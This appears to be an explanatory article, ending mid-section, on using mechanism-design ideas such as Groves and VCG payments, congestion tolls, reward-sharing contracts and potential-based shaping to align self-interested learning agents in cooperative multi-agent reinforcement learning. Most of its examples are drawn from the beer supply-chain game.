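# Reward shaping with mechanism-design principles in cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning

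## Why do agents that each minimise their own cost fail as a team?

In cooperative multi-agent reinforcement learning, several programs, called agents, learn by trial and error to do one job together. Each agent observes part of the situation, acts, and receives a reward, which is a number that grades the result. The designer usually cares about a single figure for the whole group, called the team objective, such as the total cost of running a supply chain. However, the agents learn only from the rewards they receive. If each agent's reward depends only on its own costs, every agent can learn to minimise those costs and the group can still produce a poor result for the team.

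Economists studied this problem long before programmers did. They use the term mechanism design for writing rules under which self-interested parties serve a common purpose. In machine learning, reward shaping means adding a term to an agent's reward during training to guide what it learns. Reward shaping applies the idea of mechanism design when the added term gives the agent the most reward for doing what is best for the group. Much of the work discussed here uses the beer game, a classroom exercise in which four firms pass beer down a supply chain. To see why the firms' rewards need changing, it helps to know how one agent learns and what changes when there are several.

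### How a single agent learns

*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) describes the Markov decision process, the usual model of a lone learner. A state describes the situation at one moment. In each state the agent chooses an action, moves at random to a new state, and receives a reward. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes a reward one step later worth γ times as much as the same reward now. A policy is a rule that picks an action, or a probability for each action, in every state. The agent seeks the policy with the largest expected sum of discounted rewards.

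The Q-value, Q(s, a), is the expected discounted sum of rewards when an agent takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. An agent that knows the Q-values of the best policy can act optimally by taking the action with the highest Q-value in each state.

Garrido-Merchán's smallest example is a corridor of three cells. A step to the right succeeds with probability 0.8 and otherwise leaves the agent where it was. Entering the last cell gives a reward of 1, and the discount factor γ is 0.9. From the middle cell, the value Q of stepping right satisfies Q = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.9 × Q, so Q is about 0.976. From the first cell, it is about 0.857, because the reward is one step further away.

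An agent that does not know the probabilities can estimate Q-values from experience. Q-learning starts from a guess and corrects it after every step:

$$Q(s_t,a_t) \leftarrow (1-\alpha)\,Q(s_t,a_t) + \alpha\left(r_{t+1} + \gamma \max_{a} Q(s_{t+1},a)\right)$$

The bracket on the right is a slightly better-informed estimate than the old one because it includes a reward the agent has actually received. The learning rate α sets how far the agent moves the old estimate towards the new one. A table can store the Q-values for small problems, but no table is large enough for the beer game, because a firm's stock can be any whole number, positive or negative.

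A deep Q-network (DQN) replaces the table with a neural network that takes a state as input and outputs an estimated Q-value for each action. Naive training of this network is unstable because consecutive observations are similar and because the target in the formula changes whenever the network does. To address the first problem, the DQN stores its experiences in a replay memory and trains on random samples from it. To address the second, it computes its targets with a second copy of the network, the target network, which it updates only at intervals.

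The agent must also explore, or it will never learn what the untried actions are worth. It therefore acts at random with some probability, which the designer lowers as training goes on. In the experiments in *A Deep Q-Network for the Beer Game* (Oroojlooyjadid, Nazari and colleagues, 2017), the probability fell from 0.9 to 0.1.

### Several learners and their rewards

When two learners share an environment, the result of one's action depends on what the other does. In the simplest case, all agents act once, at the same time. Game theory describes this case with a list of agents, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each agent for every combination of actions. The most important feature of such a game is how the agents' payoffs relate to one another. If every agent receives the same payoff, an outcome that is best for one is best for all. In a general-sum game, the agents have individual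 payoffs with no fixed relation to one another, so an outcome can be good for one agent and bad for another.

The prisoner's dilemma is the standard general-sum example. Each of two agents can cooperate or defect, and the payoffs, with the row agent's first, are these:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| Defect | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Theorists predict the outcome by looking for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 5. If the other agent defects, cooperating earns 0 and defecting earns 1. Defecting earns more in both cases, and the same holds for the other agent, so mutual defection is the only equilibrium. Each agent then gets 1, although each would get 3 if both cooperated.

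If each agent instead receives the sum of the two payoffs, cooperating becomes the better choice whatever the other agent does. If the other agent cooperates, cooperating yields 6 and defecting yields 5. If it defects, cooperating yields 5 and defecting yields 2. The actions and their consequences have not changed.

A designer can apply single-agent algorithms such as DQN to a game of this kind by making each agent an independent learner, which learns from its own observations and rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. Garrido-Merchán points out that this treatment is exact while the other agents' policies stay fixed but fails once they are learning too, because every agent's environment then changes as the others update their policies.

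A partner whose behaviour changes as it learns can do serious damage when an agent's best action depends on what the partner does. In the stag hunt, chasing a hare always earns an agent 3, while hunting stag earns 4 if the partner also hunts stag and 1 if the partner chases hares. Two learners can settle on hares because neither trusts the other to hunt stag. In the prisoner's dilemma, the partner's changing behaviour is harmless. Defection is best whatever the partner does, so each learner finds it easily, and the poor outcome is not caused by poor learning. The beer game can fail in both ways, and a designer who confuses them will try to fix the wrong problem.

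### The beer game

Teachers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology developed the beer game around 1960 to show management students how a supply chain behaves. Orders pass from customers through four firms, a retailer, a warehouse, a distributor and a manufacturer, and beer moves in the opposite direction. The manufacturer has an unlimited source of supply. Some versions call the warehouse a wholesaler and the manufacturer a factory.

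Each period, a firm receives any shipment that has reached it and ships what it can against the orders it has received. Its only decision is how much to order from the firm above. Orders it cannot fill become backorders, which it must ship later.

Delays make the decision hard. In the basic set-up of Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues, an order takes two periods to reach a firm's supplier and the goods take another two to arrive, so the firm waits at least four periods for anything it orders. The wait is longer if the supplier is out of stock, and in the worst case a retailer's order has to pass through all four firms, which takes 16 periods.

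Each firm also sees only its own stock, its outstanding orders, and the orders and shipments that reach it. Only the retailer sees customer demand. The players are not allowed to talk to each other, and they learn the total cost only when the game ends.

That total cost is the team objective:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{T}\sum_{i=1}^{4}\left[\,c_h^i\,(IL_t^i)^+ + c_p^i\,(IL_t^i)^-\,\right]$$

Here IL is the inventory level of firm i in period t, positive when the firm has stock on hand and negative when it has backorders. The superscript plus keeps the positive part and the superscript minus keeps the size of the negative part, so a firm never pays for both holding stock and being short in the same period. The coefficients c_h and c_p are the holding and shortage costs per unit. In the version Sterman ran at MIT (*Modeling Managerial Behavior*, 1987), each firm paid 50 cents a week for each case in stock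 and a dollar a week for each case it owed.

The formula adds up all four firms' costs, so players who are all scored on this total are playing a common-payoff game. Scoring each player only on its own costs turns the same supply chain into a general-sum game. *Dynamics of Cognitive Heterogeneity* (2026), a study of language-model agents in the beer game, takes this second approach and gives each of its four agents an incentive to minimise its own holding and backlog costs.

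### The bullwhip effect and two ordering rules

People play the beer game badly. Sterman collected 48 games over four years and kept the 11 with reliable records, which gave him 44 players, including students and senior executives. Each chain started with 12 cases at every firm and customer demand of 4 cases a week. In week 5 demand rose to 8 and stayed there. Each firm only needed to double its orders and make up a temporary shortfall, but orders swung widely, and the swings grew up the chain. The manufacturer's orders peaked at an average of 32 cases a week, and their variance was 5.5 times that of the retailer's. Backlogs peaked first, at about 35 cases, and then late deliveries built up surplus stock of about 40 cases.

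This growth in the variability of orders from one firm to the next is called the bullwhip effect. It was expensive, with the average team spending ten times as much as a benchmark that Sterman computed by simulation under the limits on information that the players faced.

Some causes of the bullwhip effect are rational. Firms order in batches to save money, stock up when prices dip, and inflate their orders when they expect a supplier to ration. But these causes don't fully explain the effect. In *Behavioral Causes of the Bullwhip Effect*, Croson and Donohue (2006) removed the usual operational causes and told every player how demand was distributed, and the effect persisted.

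It also happens without human players. Long, Simchi-Levi and colleagues (2026), in *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management*, put a language-model agent in each of the four roles. Their best configuration cut costs by up to 80% compared with student teams playing under the same conditions. But the agents' decisions varied from one run to the next, and the variation increased further up the supply chain, even when customer demand was identical in every run.

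A firm following a base-stock policy adds its stock on hand to what it has on order, subtracts its backorders, and orders enough to bring the result up to a fixed level. With a level of 8, a firm that has 3 units in stock, 4 on order and no backorders orders 1. From then on it orders exactly what its customer ordered in the period before, so demand passes up the chain without amplification. If ordering has no fixed cost, capacity is unlimited and costs are linear, as in the beer game, a base-stock policy is optimal at every firm as long as all the firms follow it. If only the retailer pays for shortages, an algorithm that Clark and Scarf published in 1960 computes the best levels. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues stress that once some players stop following the policy, nobody knows the form of the best reply.

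Sterman also modelled what people do instead. His idea was that a player starts from a forecast of demand and adjusts it for whatever looks wrong. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use a version of this rule, which they call the Sterman formula, to simulate human team-mates. Slightly rearranged, it reads:

$$q = \max\{0,\; d + u\,(a - IL) + v\,(b - OO)\}$$

The order q starts from the incoming order d, which serves as the forecast. It rises when the inventory level IL is below a target a and when the quantity on order OO is below a target b. The weights in the simulations are u = 0.5 and v = 0.2.

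The difference between those weights causes the over-reaction. A firm that is four units short of its target orders two extra. Next period those two units are still on their way and the shelf is still four short, so the firm orders extra again, and the units already coming reduce the new order by only 0.4. On average, Sterman's players took account of about a third of what they had on order, close to the two-fifths that the weights 0.5 and 0.2 imply. The lowest-cost parameters he found by simulation gave full weight to both gaps, which turns the rule into a base-stock policy when the forecast is constant.

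Sterman's players had good reason to work for the team, because each staked a dollar and the team with the lowest total cost won the pot. They still failed because of poor judgement.

### When ordering nothing is the best policy

Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use a thought experiment to describe a different kind of failure and argue for changing the rewards. In it, every firm pays to hold stock, but only the retailer pays for shortages. The beer game is commonly set up this way, on the reasoning that the real harm from shortages is unhappy customers. The retailer follows a base-stock policy, while the warehouse, the distributor and the manufacturer each use a well-trained DQN rewarded for keeping that firm's own cost low.

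In the basic test case, holding a unit costs 2 at every firm, and a missing unit costs 2 at the retailer and 0 elsewhere. The warehouse's cost in any period is therefore twice its stock on hand, and it can bring this to zero, the minimum, and keep it there by ordering nothing. The same is true of the distributor and the manufacturer. So once the three networks have learned their Q-values correctly, each orders nothing in every period. The retailer sells whatever stock was already in the chain and then receives no more.

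The retailer cannot end the shortage on its own. Its base-stock rule counts undelivered goods as on order, so it keeps ordering the amount customers demand while unmet orders grow. Ordering more would not help because there are no goods to send. No firm can gain by changing only its own policy, so the firms' policies form a Nash equilibrium even though they leave the chain short of goods.

Customers in this test case ask for 0, 1 or 2 units with equal probability, an average of 1 per period. Once the shelves and the pipeline are empty, the retailer's backorders grow by about one unit every period, and its cost per period rises by about 2. Over 100 periods the total is roughly 10,100, an average of 101 per period. When all four firms follow their optimal base-stock policies, Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues put the whole chain's cost at about 2.07 per period, nearly fifty times less.

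The upstream firms gain very little by making the chain fail. Under optimal play, the warehouse pays about 0.06 per period, the distributor 0.03 and the manufacturer nothing measurable, so together they save less than a tenth of a unit per period. A firm that already owes goods can order more and ship them on at once without paying to hold them. Several policies therefore cost it nothing, and some of those keep beer flowing. But its reward gives it no reason to prefer those policies, and it must pay to hold any goods that arrive before anyone wants them.

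Better learning would not fix this. A larger network, longer training or more careful exploration would bring each firm's estimates closer to the true Q-values of its own problem, where the optimal order is zero. A less accurate learner that sometimes ordered by mistake would serve customers better. Full information would not help either, because a warehouse manager who could see the retailer's empty shelves would still bear none of their cost. Agents in the prisoner's dilemma also fail because they understand their payoffs correctly.

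More capable agents do help when they share the goal of lowering the team's total cost. Long and colleagues gave their language-model agents this goal and found that the choice of model mattered more than anything else they varied. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-5 mini cut the supply chain's cost by 70%. With private rewards, each agent would use the extra ability to keep as little stock as possible at its own firm. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues therefore adjust the reward as well as the DQN algorithm when they train an agent for the beer game, feeding the other players' costs back to it after each training game.

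Total starvation in this example depends on shortages being free upstream. A real warehouse that never delivered would lose its customers, and in Sterman's version every firm pays a dollar for each case it owes, so a firm that ordered nothing would soon be paying heavily. A private penalty like this gives a firm a reason to hold some stock, but not necessarily the amount that minimises the chain's total cost. *Competitive and Cooperative Inventory Policies in a Two-Stage Supply Chain* analyses a supplier and a retailer that each choose a base-stock level to minimise their own costs, where the supplier too may pay a penalty when consumers have to wait. The game nearly always has exactly one Nash equilibrium, and it differs from the policy that minimises total cost. Competition raises total cost by a fraction of a percent in some cases and enormously in others. Simple linear payments between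 the two firms are enough to make the cheapest policy for the chain an equilibrium.

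## What does mechanism design say about aligning self-interested agents?

Linear payments align the firms' incentives in the two-stage supply chain by making the amount each firm pays depend on the costs its decisions impose on the other. Mechanism design is the general theory of such rules. The prisoner's dilemma shows how much a rule has to change the agents' payoffs to work.

### Giving weight to the other agent's payoff

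Cooperation became the better choice in the prisoner's dilemma when each agent received the sum of the two payoffs. A smaller change is enough. Suppose each agent receives its own payoff plus w times the other's. The row agent then faces these totals:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | 3 + 3w | 5w |
| Defect | 5 | 1 + w |

If the other agent cooperates, cooperating is better when 3 + 3w exceeds 5, or w > 2/3. If the other agent defects, cooperating is better when 5w exceeds 1 + w, or w > 1/4. So when w exceeds 2/3, cooperation is dominant, meaning it is the best choice whatever the other agent does. When w is between 1/4 and 2/3, each agent does best by doing the opposite of the other. The game then has equilibria in which one agent cooperates and the other defects, for a combined payoff of 5, which is more than the 2 from mutual defection but less than the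 6 from mutual cooperation.

Apt and Schäfer (2011), in *Selfishness Level of Strategic Games*, turn this threshold into a measure. They add α times the group's total payoff to each agent's own payoff and find the smallest α that makes a group optimum a Nash equilibrium. Since the total includes the agent's own payoff, this is equivalent to using the weight w = α/(1 + α), so the threshold of 2/3 corresponds to α = 2.

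The required weight depends on how the agents affect one another. In a prisoner's dilemma with n players, where cooperating lowers an agent's own payoff by c and raises each other agent's payoff by b, their result amounts to w = c/(b(n − 1)). A larger group needs a smaller weight because each act of cooperation helps more agents. In the public goods game, where players contribute to a fund that is multiplied and shared equally, a larger group needs a larger weight because each contributor gets back less of what it put in. If the fund is doubled, two players need a weight of 0, four need 1/3, and the weight approaches 1/2 as the group grows.

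In some games no weight w below 1 is enough. Apt and Schäfer's examples include Cournot competition, where firms choose how much to produce and the price falls as total output rises. When output maximises joint profit, a tiny increase by one firm leaves joint profit almost unchanged but raises that firm's own profit at the others' expense. A firm that gives the others' losses less than full weight therefore still gains by producing a little more. The same reasoning applies when agents can vary their quantities smoothly, the group's optimum lies between the smallest and largest amounts they can choose, and a small change by one agent affects the others. In the public goods game a smaller weight is enough because the optimum is for everyone to contribute the maximum, which nobody can exceed. Giving the others full weight, w = 1, removes the incentive to deviate from the group's optimum in every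 case, and the best-known mechanisms do this.

### Private information and the parts of a mechanism

The designer could choose w in these examples because the payoffs were known. In most economic problems, each agent's preferences are private, so the designer has to ask about them and may get false answers. Nisan's *Introduction to Mechanism Design (for Computer Scientists)* illustrates this with the sale of a single item that should go to whoever values it most. If the seller gives the item for free to the person who names the highest value, everyone exaggerates. Making the winner pay the value it named leads everyone to understate their value in the hope of a bargain.

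A mechanism consists of a rule that selects an outcome from the agents' reports and a rule that sets each agent's payment. If agent i places value v_i(a) on outcome a, its utility is v_i(a) minus its payment. The mechanism is incentive compatible if no agent can gain by misreporting its values, whatever the others report. A weaker version requires only that no agent can gain by misreporting when the others report truthfully.

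Two further properties are budget balance and individual rationality. A mechanism is budget balanced if the payments add up to zero, so the organiser neither subsidises the agents nor profits from them. It is individually rational if no agent ends up worse off by taking part than by staying out.

The payments are essential. Nisan proves the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem: a voting rule without money that can produce at least three outcomes, and lets people rank them in any order, is incentive compatible only if it is a dictatorship. Money avoids this result because it measures how much an agent prefers one outcome to another and the organiser can transfer it between agents.

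### The Groves transfer

Groves (1973), in *Incentives in Teams*, set out to make the managers of a large organisation behave as if they shared its goal. In the model, partly independent subunits are linked only by the decisions of a head office. Each manager knows the conditions in one subunit and reports them to the head office, which then makes decisions such as how to divide a scarce resource. A manager who cares only about their own subunit's profit may gain by lying.

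Groves first considers two familiar pay schemes. In one, the head of the organisation pays a wage only to managers who make the right decision. The head must then know what that decision was, which is unreasonable to expect in a complex organisation. In the other, the head gives every manager a share of the total profit. This requires much less information, but everyone shares the loss when one manager performs badly.

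The Groves transfer pays each agent the total value that all the others report for the chosen outcome. Let r_j(a) be the value that agent j reports for outcome a. The head chooses the outcome a* with the largest total of reported values, and agent i ends up with

$$v_i(a^*) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(a^*)$$

The head, meanwhile, has chosen a* to maximise

$$r_i(a) + \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(a)$$

The two expressions differ only in the first term. If agent i reports truthfully, r_i equals v_i and the head maximises exactly what the agent receives. A false report therefore cannot give the agent a better outcome, whether or not the other agents are honest.

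Suppose three firms must choose between a shared depot in the north and one in the south. Firm A values the northern site at 5, firm B values the southern site at 3, and firm C values the southern site at 4. Each values the other site at nothing. The southern site is chosen because its total value is 7, compared with 5 for the northern site. Firm A receives a transfer of 3 + 4 = 7, firm B receives 4 and firm C receives 3, so every firm ends up with 7, the value of the decision to the whole group. If firm A had claimed that the northern site was worth 8 to it, that site would have been chosen, but firm A would have ended up with only 5, because its transfer would have been zero.

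Profit sharing also ties each agent's payoff to the total, but it gives a weaker guarantee. According to *The Groves Scheme, Profit Sharing and Moral Hazard*, when managers do not mind effort, honesty is a dominant strategy under the Groves scheme but only a Nash equilibrium under profit sharing. In the depot example, suppose firm C wrongly reports that the southern site is worth nothing to it. Under profit sharing, the firms divide the true total, so firm B should exaggerate its own value to get the southern site chosen, since that site is really worth 7. Under the Groves scheme, firm B's transfer depends on firm C's report. Firm B earns 5 if it reports honestly and the depot goes north, but only 3 if it exaggerates to move the depot south.

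The weakness of the Groves scheme is its cost. The organiser pays out 14 for a depot worth 7. In general, for each unit of value that one agent receives, the organiser pays one unit to each of the others, so with n agents the total payment is n − 1 times the value of the outcome.

### The VCG payment

The organiser can recover the money by charging each agent a fee that the agent's own report cannot affect. Because the fee is the same whatever the agent reports, it does not change which report is best for the agent.

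The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) mechanism sets the fee at the highest total value the other agents could have reached if agent i had not been there. Subtracting the Groves transfer from this fee gives the amount the agent pays overall:

$$p_i = \max_{b}\sum_{j\neq i} r_j(b) \;-\; \sum_{j\neq i} r_j(a^*)$$

The first sum is what the others could have had without agent i, and the second is what they get with it there. The VCG payment is therefore the loss that the agent's presence causes to everyone else. For the depot, the figures are these:

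| Firm | Value of the southern site | Groves transfer | Fee | VCG payment | Final utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 7 | 7 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 3 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 4 | 3 | 5 | 2 | 2 |

Firm A pays nothing because the southern site would have won without it. Without firm B, the northern site would have won by 5 to 4, so the others lose 1 because of firm B, and firm B pays that amount. Similarly, when a single item is sold, the winner deprives the runner-up of the item and so pays the runner-up's bid. This is Vickrey's second-price auction, which solves Nisan's problem because a bidder's own bid determines whether it wins but not how much it pays.

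The organiser of the depot vote now has a surplus of 3. Returning 1 to each firm would remove the incentive to report truthfully. Suppose firm B reports a value of 2 when its true value is 3. The south still wins and firm B still pays 1, but firm C's payment rises from 2 to 3. Each firm's rebate therefore rises to 4/3, and firm B gains a third of a unit by lying. The organiser can add or subtract any amount from an agent's payment without affecting the incentive, as long as that agent cannot influence the amount.

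Other problems lead to a deficit. *The Problem of Social Cost in Multi-Agent General Reinforcement Learning* (Ng, Yang-Zhao and Cadogan-Cowper, 2025) gives the example of a buyer and a seller who should trade because the good is worth 10 to the buyer and only 6 to the seller. With the usual VCG fee, the seller would lose by taking part, because the formula counts the seller keeping its own good as a harm to the buyer. If the mechanism instead charges nothing when no trade takes place, the buyer pays 6 and the seller receives 10. The organiser must cover the difference of 4, which equals the entire gain from the trade.

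### Payments over time

The depot involves a single decision, while agents in a supply chain decide every period and their choices affect what they can do later. *Optimal Coordinated Planning Amongst Self-Interested Agents with Private State* (Cavallo, Parkes and Singh, 2006) extends the Groves transfer to this case. Each agent has its own Markov decision process, and a central planner knows these models but cannot see which state each agent is in. The paper's example is a taxi dispatcher who wants to maximise total profit. Each driver knows their own location and may lie about it to get more fares.

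In the mechanism that they call Sequential-Groves, every agent reports its state in each period. The planner looks up the best joint action for the reported states, carries it out, and pays each agent the sum of the rewards that the others receive in that period. An honest agent's expected discounted income is then

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t \sum_{j} r_j(s_j^t, a_j^t)\right]$$

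where r_j now stands for agent j's reward and the inner sum runs over all the agents, including the one being paid. This is precisely the quantity that the planner's policy maximises. If the others are honest, a false report can only lead the planner to a joint action that is worse for the group, and therefore worse for the liar. The argument holds from every state, including those that follow earlier lies, so an agent has no reason to start lying later. It does require all the agents to use the same discount factor. An agent that cared less about the future than the planner would be maximising a different sum.

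As in the one-off case, the planner's expected payments total n − 1 times the value of the best joint policy. Cavallo and colleagues recover this amount with a second mechanism, Sequential-VCG, which deducts a constant from each agent's transfer in every period. The constant is (1 − γ) times the value that the other agents can expect under the optimal policy from the starting state. Over the whole future, the discounted deductions add up to that value, so the planner expects to break even and each agent expects to keep what it earns itself. The planner computes the constant before any agent reports, so no report can change it. The standard VCG fee instead uses what the others could achieve if the agent were absent.

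If the deduction is fixed in advance, an unlucky agent can end up worse off than if it had left. In one example, an agent earns 0.4 per period and pays a deduction of 0.5, because the other agent is equally likely to end up earning 0 or 1 in every later period. If the other agent ends up with 0, the first loses 0.1 per period from then on and would rather leave. The planner could avoid this by basing the deduction on actual outcomes, but some agents can influence those outcomes through their reports, so they would have a reason to lie to lower their own deductions.

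Ng and colleagues propose a version for reinforcement learners, in which each agent submits a value for every joint action, and the mechanism selects the joint action with the highest total and applies VCG charges. If the agents know the environment completely, each does best by reporting truthfully when the others do, but Ng and colleagues call this assumption extreme. Learners have to estimate their values, and they need to account for the charges consistently. In one example, two agents compete for a treasure worth 100 to the first and 90 to the second. If the first agent deducts the expected charge of 90 before submitting its value and the second deducts nothing, the submitted values are 10 and 90, and the second agent gets the treasure even though it is worth more to the first.

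### Pigou's two roads

A designer can sometimes align agents by setting a price, without reports from them. The classic example is from the economist Arthur Pigou in 1920. Two roads connect the same two places. The upper road always takes one hour, and the lower road takes x hours, where x is the fraction of drivers using it.

The lower road never takes longer than an hour, so every driver has a reason to choose it. With all of them on it, x = 1 and everyone takes an hour. If half the drivers used the upper road, they would still take an hour, while the other half would take 30 minutes. The average would be ½ × 1 + ½ × ½ = 0.75 hours. The average trip under selfish routing is therefore 4/3 as long as under the best routing, a ratio known as the price of anarchy. *When is selfish routing bad?* (2017) credits Roughgarden and Tardos with proving in 2002 that this ratio never exceeds 4/3 in any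 road network where delays rise linearly with traffic.

Selfish choices waste much more time when travel time rises more steeply with traffic. If the lower road takes x^d hours, everybody still uses it and takes an hour. *Resource Augmentation* (2020) gives the average travel time after sending a small fraction ε of the traffic by the upper road as ε + (1 − ε)^(d+1) hours. When d is 20, diverting a tenth of the drivers brings the average down to about 0.21 hours.

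Each driver on the lower road bears a delay of x but ignores the delay they cause others. One more driver slows everyone on the road slightly, and in the linear case these added delays also total x. A toll worth x hours makes the driver bear both. Delay plus toll on the lower road is then 2x, so drivers divide between the roads until 2x = 1, and half take each road, which is the optimum. *Topology-Aware Congestion Pricing* (2026) states the general rule that the toll on each road equals its traffic in the optimal pattern times the rate at which its delay grows with traffic. Like a VCG payment, the toll charges each driver for the harm they cause everyone else.

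The designer needs to know something about demand to set the toll. In an example from *Demand-Independent Optimal Tolls* (2017), a planner expects a quarter of the usual traffic and sets the toll at 1/4. If all the usual traffic arrives instead, drivers take the lower road until x + 1/4 = 1, which puts three-quarters of them on it and makes the average journey 0.81 hours. But in this network, a fixed toll of 1/2 gives the best result at every level of demand, including low demand, when all drivers should take the lower road and still do.

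Although the toll cuts the average journey to 0.75 hours, the drivers are no better off. Those on the lower road spend half an hour and pay a toll worth another half-hour, and those on the upper road spend an hour, so each bears a cost of 1, as before. The average saving of 0.25 hours is equal to the average toll paid. *The Price of Anarchy in Transportation Networks* (2007) makes the same point about tolls in general, which help drivers only if somebody returns the money to them.

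### A trainer's rewards and real payments

A programmer who trains all the agents does not need to balance a budget, because a reward is a number in the training code and adding to one agent's reward takes nothing away from anyone. Footnotes in Groves's 1973 paper suggest treating the managers' compensation as a "success indicator" instead of money, in which case the amounts need not add up to any particular sum. The programmer can therefore give every agent the full value received by all the others. The programmer can also subtract a term that the agent cannot influence, as difference rewards do to make the agent's own contribution easier to detect.

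The trainer also avoids other constraints, because agents in a simulator cannot refuse to take part and the trainer can read their costs directly instead of asking for them. Oroojlooyjadid and colleagues use a transfer of this kind when they feed the other players' costs back to a beer-game agent after each training game.

However, the analogy is limited because the two settings differ in who makes the decisions. In the depot vote and the taxi problem, a planner chooses the joint action, so honest reports are enough to produce the best outcome. In most multi-agent reinforcement learning, each agent chooses its own action. Rewarding every agent with the group's total makes the best joint action an equilibrium, but there may also be worse equilibria. In the stag hunt from the previous section, two agents that both hunt stag earn 8 in total, two that both chase hares earn 6, and a mixed pair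 earns 4. If both are chasing hares, an agent rewarded with the total would lose by switching to stag alone, so the agents can get stuck even though their incentives are perfectly aligned.

All the problems that the trainer avoided return when the agents belong to different firms. In the beer-game test case where only the retailer pays for shortages, optimal play costs the whole chain 2.07 per period. Because the payoffs are costs, a Groves transfer becomes a charge, and each firm bears the other three firms' costs on top of its own. The warehouse's bill would rise from 0.06 to 2.07 per period, which no warehouse would accept. An organiser could offset this with a fixed payment of 2.01 per period, calculated in advance, as in Sequential-VCG. The warehouse would then expect to pay 0.06 and would still lose heavily if it stopped ordering. But it would also bear the cost of every unlucky run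 of demand at the retailer, and the organiser would have to trust the costs the firms reported.

Willis, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Resolving social dilemmas with minimal reward transfer*, object that reward shaping often leaves open where the extra reward comes from, and that a self-interested agent may have no reason to adopt it. They suggest a contract in which each agent keeps a share s of its reward and divides the rest equally among the others. The total stays the same, so no outside reward is needed. In the prisoner's dilemma above, cooperation becomes dominant when each agent keeps less than 3/5. At 3/5, the ratio of the weight on the other's payoff to the weight on its own is 2/5 to 3/5, or 2/3 as before. Both agents would sign because each ends up with 3 instead of 1.

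Agents can keep more of their rewards if they direct transfers to the agents whose actions affect them. In a three-player version where each player's cooperation benefits only the next player in a circle, equal sharing again requires everyone to keep no more than 3/5. If each player pays only the one whose actions affect it, everyone can keep 3/4. The agreement still has to be enforced, and the paper suggests courts, self-executing computer contracts, or programs that inspect one another's code before they act. The method also assumes that all the agents prefer joint cooperation to joint defection. This fails in the beer-game test case because the upstream firms are very slightly better off when the chain starves, so they would want compensation before signing.

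*Quantifying the Self-Interest Level of Markov Social Dilemmas* (Willis, Du and colleagues, 2025) tests this kind of sharing on learning agents. In the game Commons Harvest, agents pick apples that regrow more slowly as a patch empties and never regrow once it is bare. Groups of two to four selfish learners managed the apples well, but groups of five or more stripped the patches. The paper then gradually lowers the share of its own reward that each agent keeps in a group of seven. The group collected an average of 295 apples per game when each agent kept a share of 0.33, and 540 when each kept 0.29. In Clean Up, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the best result came at a share of 0.25. One agent only cleaned, and all its reward came from what the others shared.

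With seven agents, these shares mean that each agent valued another's reward at 40% of its own in Commons Harvest and 50% in Clean Up. When the researchers trained new agents as a check, these partial weights did slightly better than an equal split, which gives every agent the team's average reward. The theory doesn't explain this, since valuing others' rewards as much as one's own always makes cooperation worthwhile. The researchers suspect that agents learn more easily when their own actions have a larger effect on their reward. The evidence for an advantage over an equal split is weak, because there were only five training runs per setting.

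Sharing rewards did not help in a third game, Externality Mushrooms, where selfish agents already had good reason to cooperate. Eating a green mushroom rewards everyone and makes more green ones grow, so in the long run it benefits even an agent that cares only about itself. Agents that trained in the full group of five from the start did not learn this because the benefit arrives many steps later, and they ate the red mushrooms that rewarded them immediately. Agents that started alone and were joined by partners one at a time learned to eat the green ones with no change to their rewards.

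## Which shaping terms change what agents want, and which do not?

A shaping term can help agents find behaviour that their rewards already favour, or it can change which behaviour the rewards favour. Selfish agents in Externality Mushrooms needed only the first kind of help, because they already had good reason to cooperate. That help would make no difference in the prisoner's dilemma, where a selfish agent gets more reward by defecting. In 1999 Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described a form of shaping term that can guide a learner without changing which behaviour is best.

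### A shaping term that cancels out

The obvious way to guide a learner is to pay it for progress. When Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for riding towards a goal, without charging it for riding away, it rode in circles. Ng, Harada and Russell avoid this with a potential Φ, a function that assigns a number to each state, such as a higher number nearer the goal. When the agent moves from state s to state s′, the shaping term is

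$$F(s,s') = \gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where γ is the learner's own discount factor. The agent gains potential when it enters a state and gives it up when it leaves. Their theorem, which Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, sets out in lecture form, is that every policy that is optimal with this term is also optimal without it, and vice versa.

The quickest proof adds up the shaping terms over T steps:

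$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\gamma^t\left[\gamma\,\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\right] = \gamma^T\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

The potential of the second state, Φ(s₁), is added when the agent enters that state and subtracted when it leaves, both times multiplied by γ, so the two terms cancel. The same happens for every state between the first and the last, which makes this a telescoping sum. The last state's term, γᵀΦ(s_T), shrinks to zero as T grows if the process never ends, γ is below 1, and the potentials are bounded. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which depends only on where the agent started. Shaping therefore changes the value of every policy by the same amount, so their ranking and the gaps between them stay the same.

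The shaping rewards cancel in the three-cell corridor from the first section. Let the middle cell have a potential of 0.5 and the other two cells 0, with γ = 0.9. Moving from the first cell to the middle gives a reward of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45. Moving on to the last cell gives −0.5, which is worth −0.45 after one step of discounting, so the total is zero. If the agent slips once and stays in the middle, that step gives −0.05, discounted to −0.045, and the −0.5 comes one step later, discounted to −0.405. The total is 0.45 − 0.045 − 0.405, again zero. The agent still gets an earlier signal, because it now receives a reward for its first useful step.

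The ideal potential is the value of each state under the best policy, which is about 0.857 for the first cell and 0.976 for the middle one. With this potential, a step to the right from the first cell has an expected shaped reward of 0, while an action that leaves the agent in place has a shaped reward of −0.086. The agent could choose correctly by looking one step ahead. A designer who knew these values would not need to train an agent, so in practice designers use rough estimates, such as the distance to the goal.

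### In what sense the form is necessary

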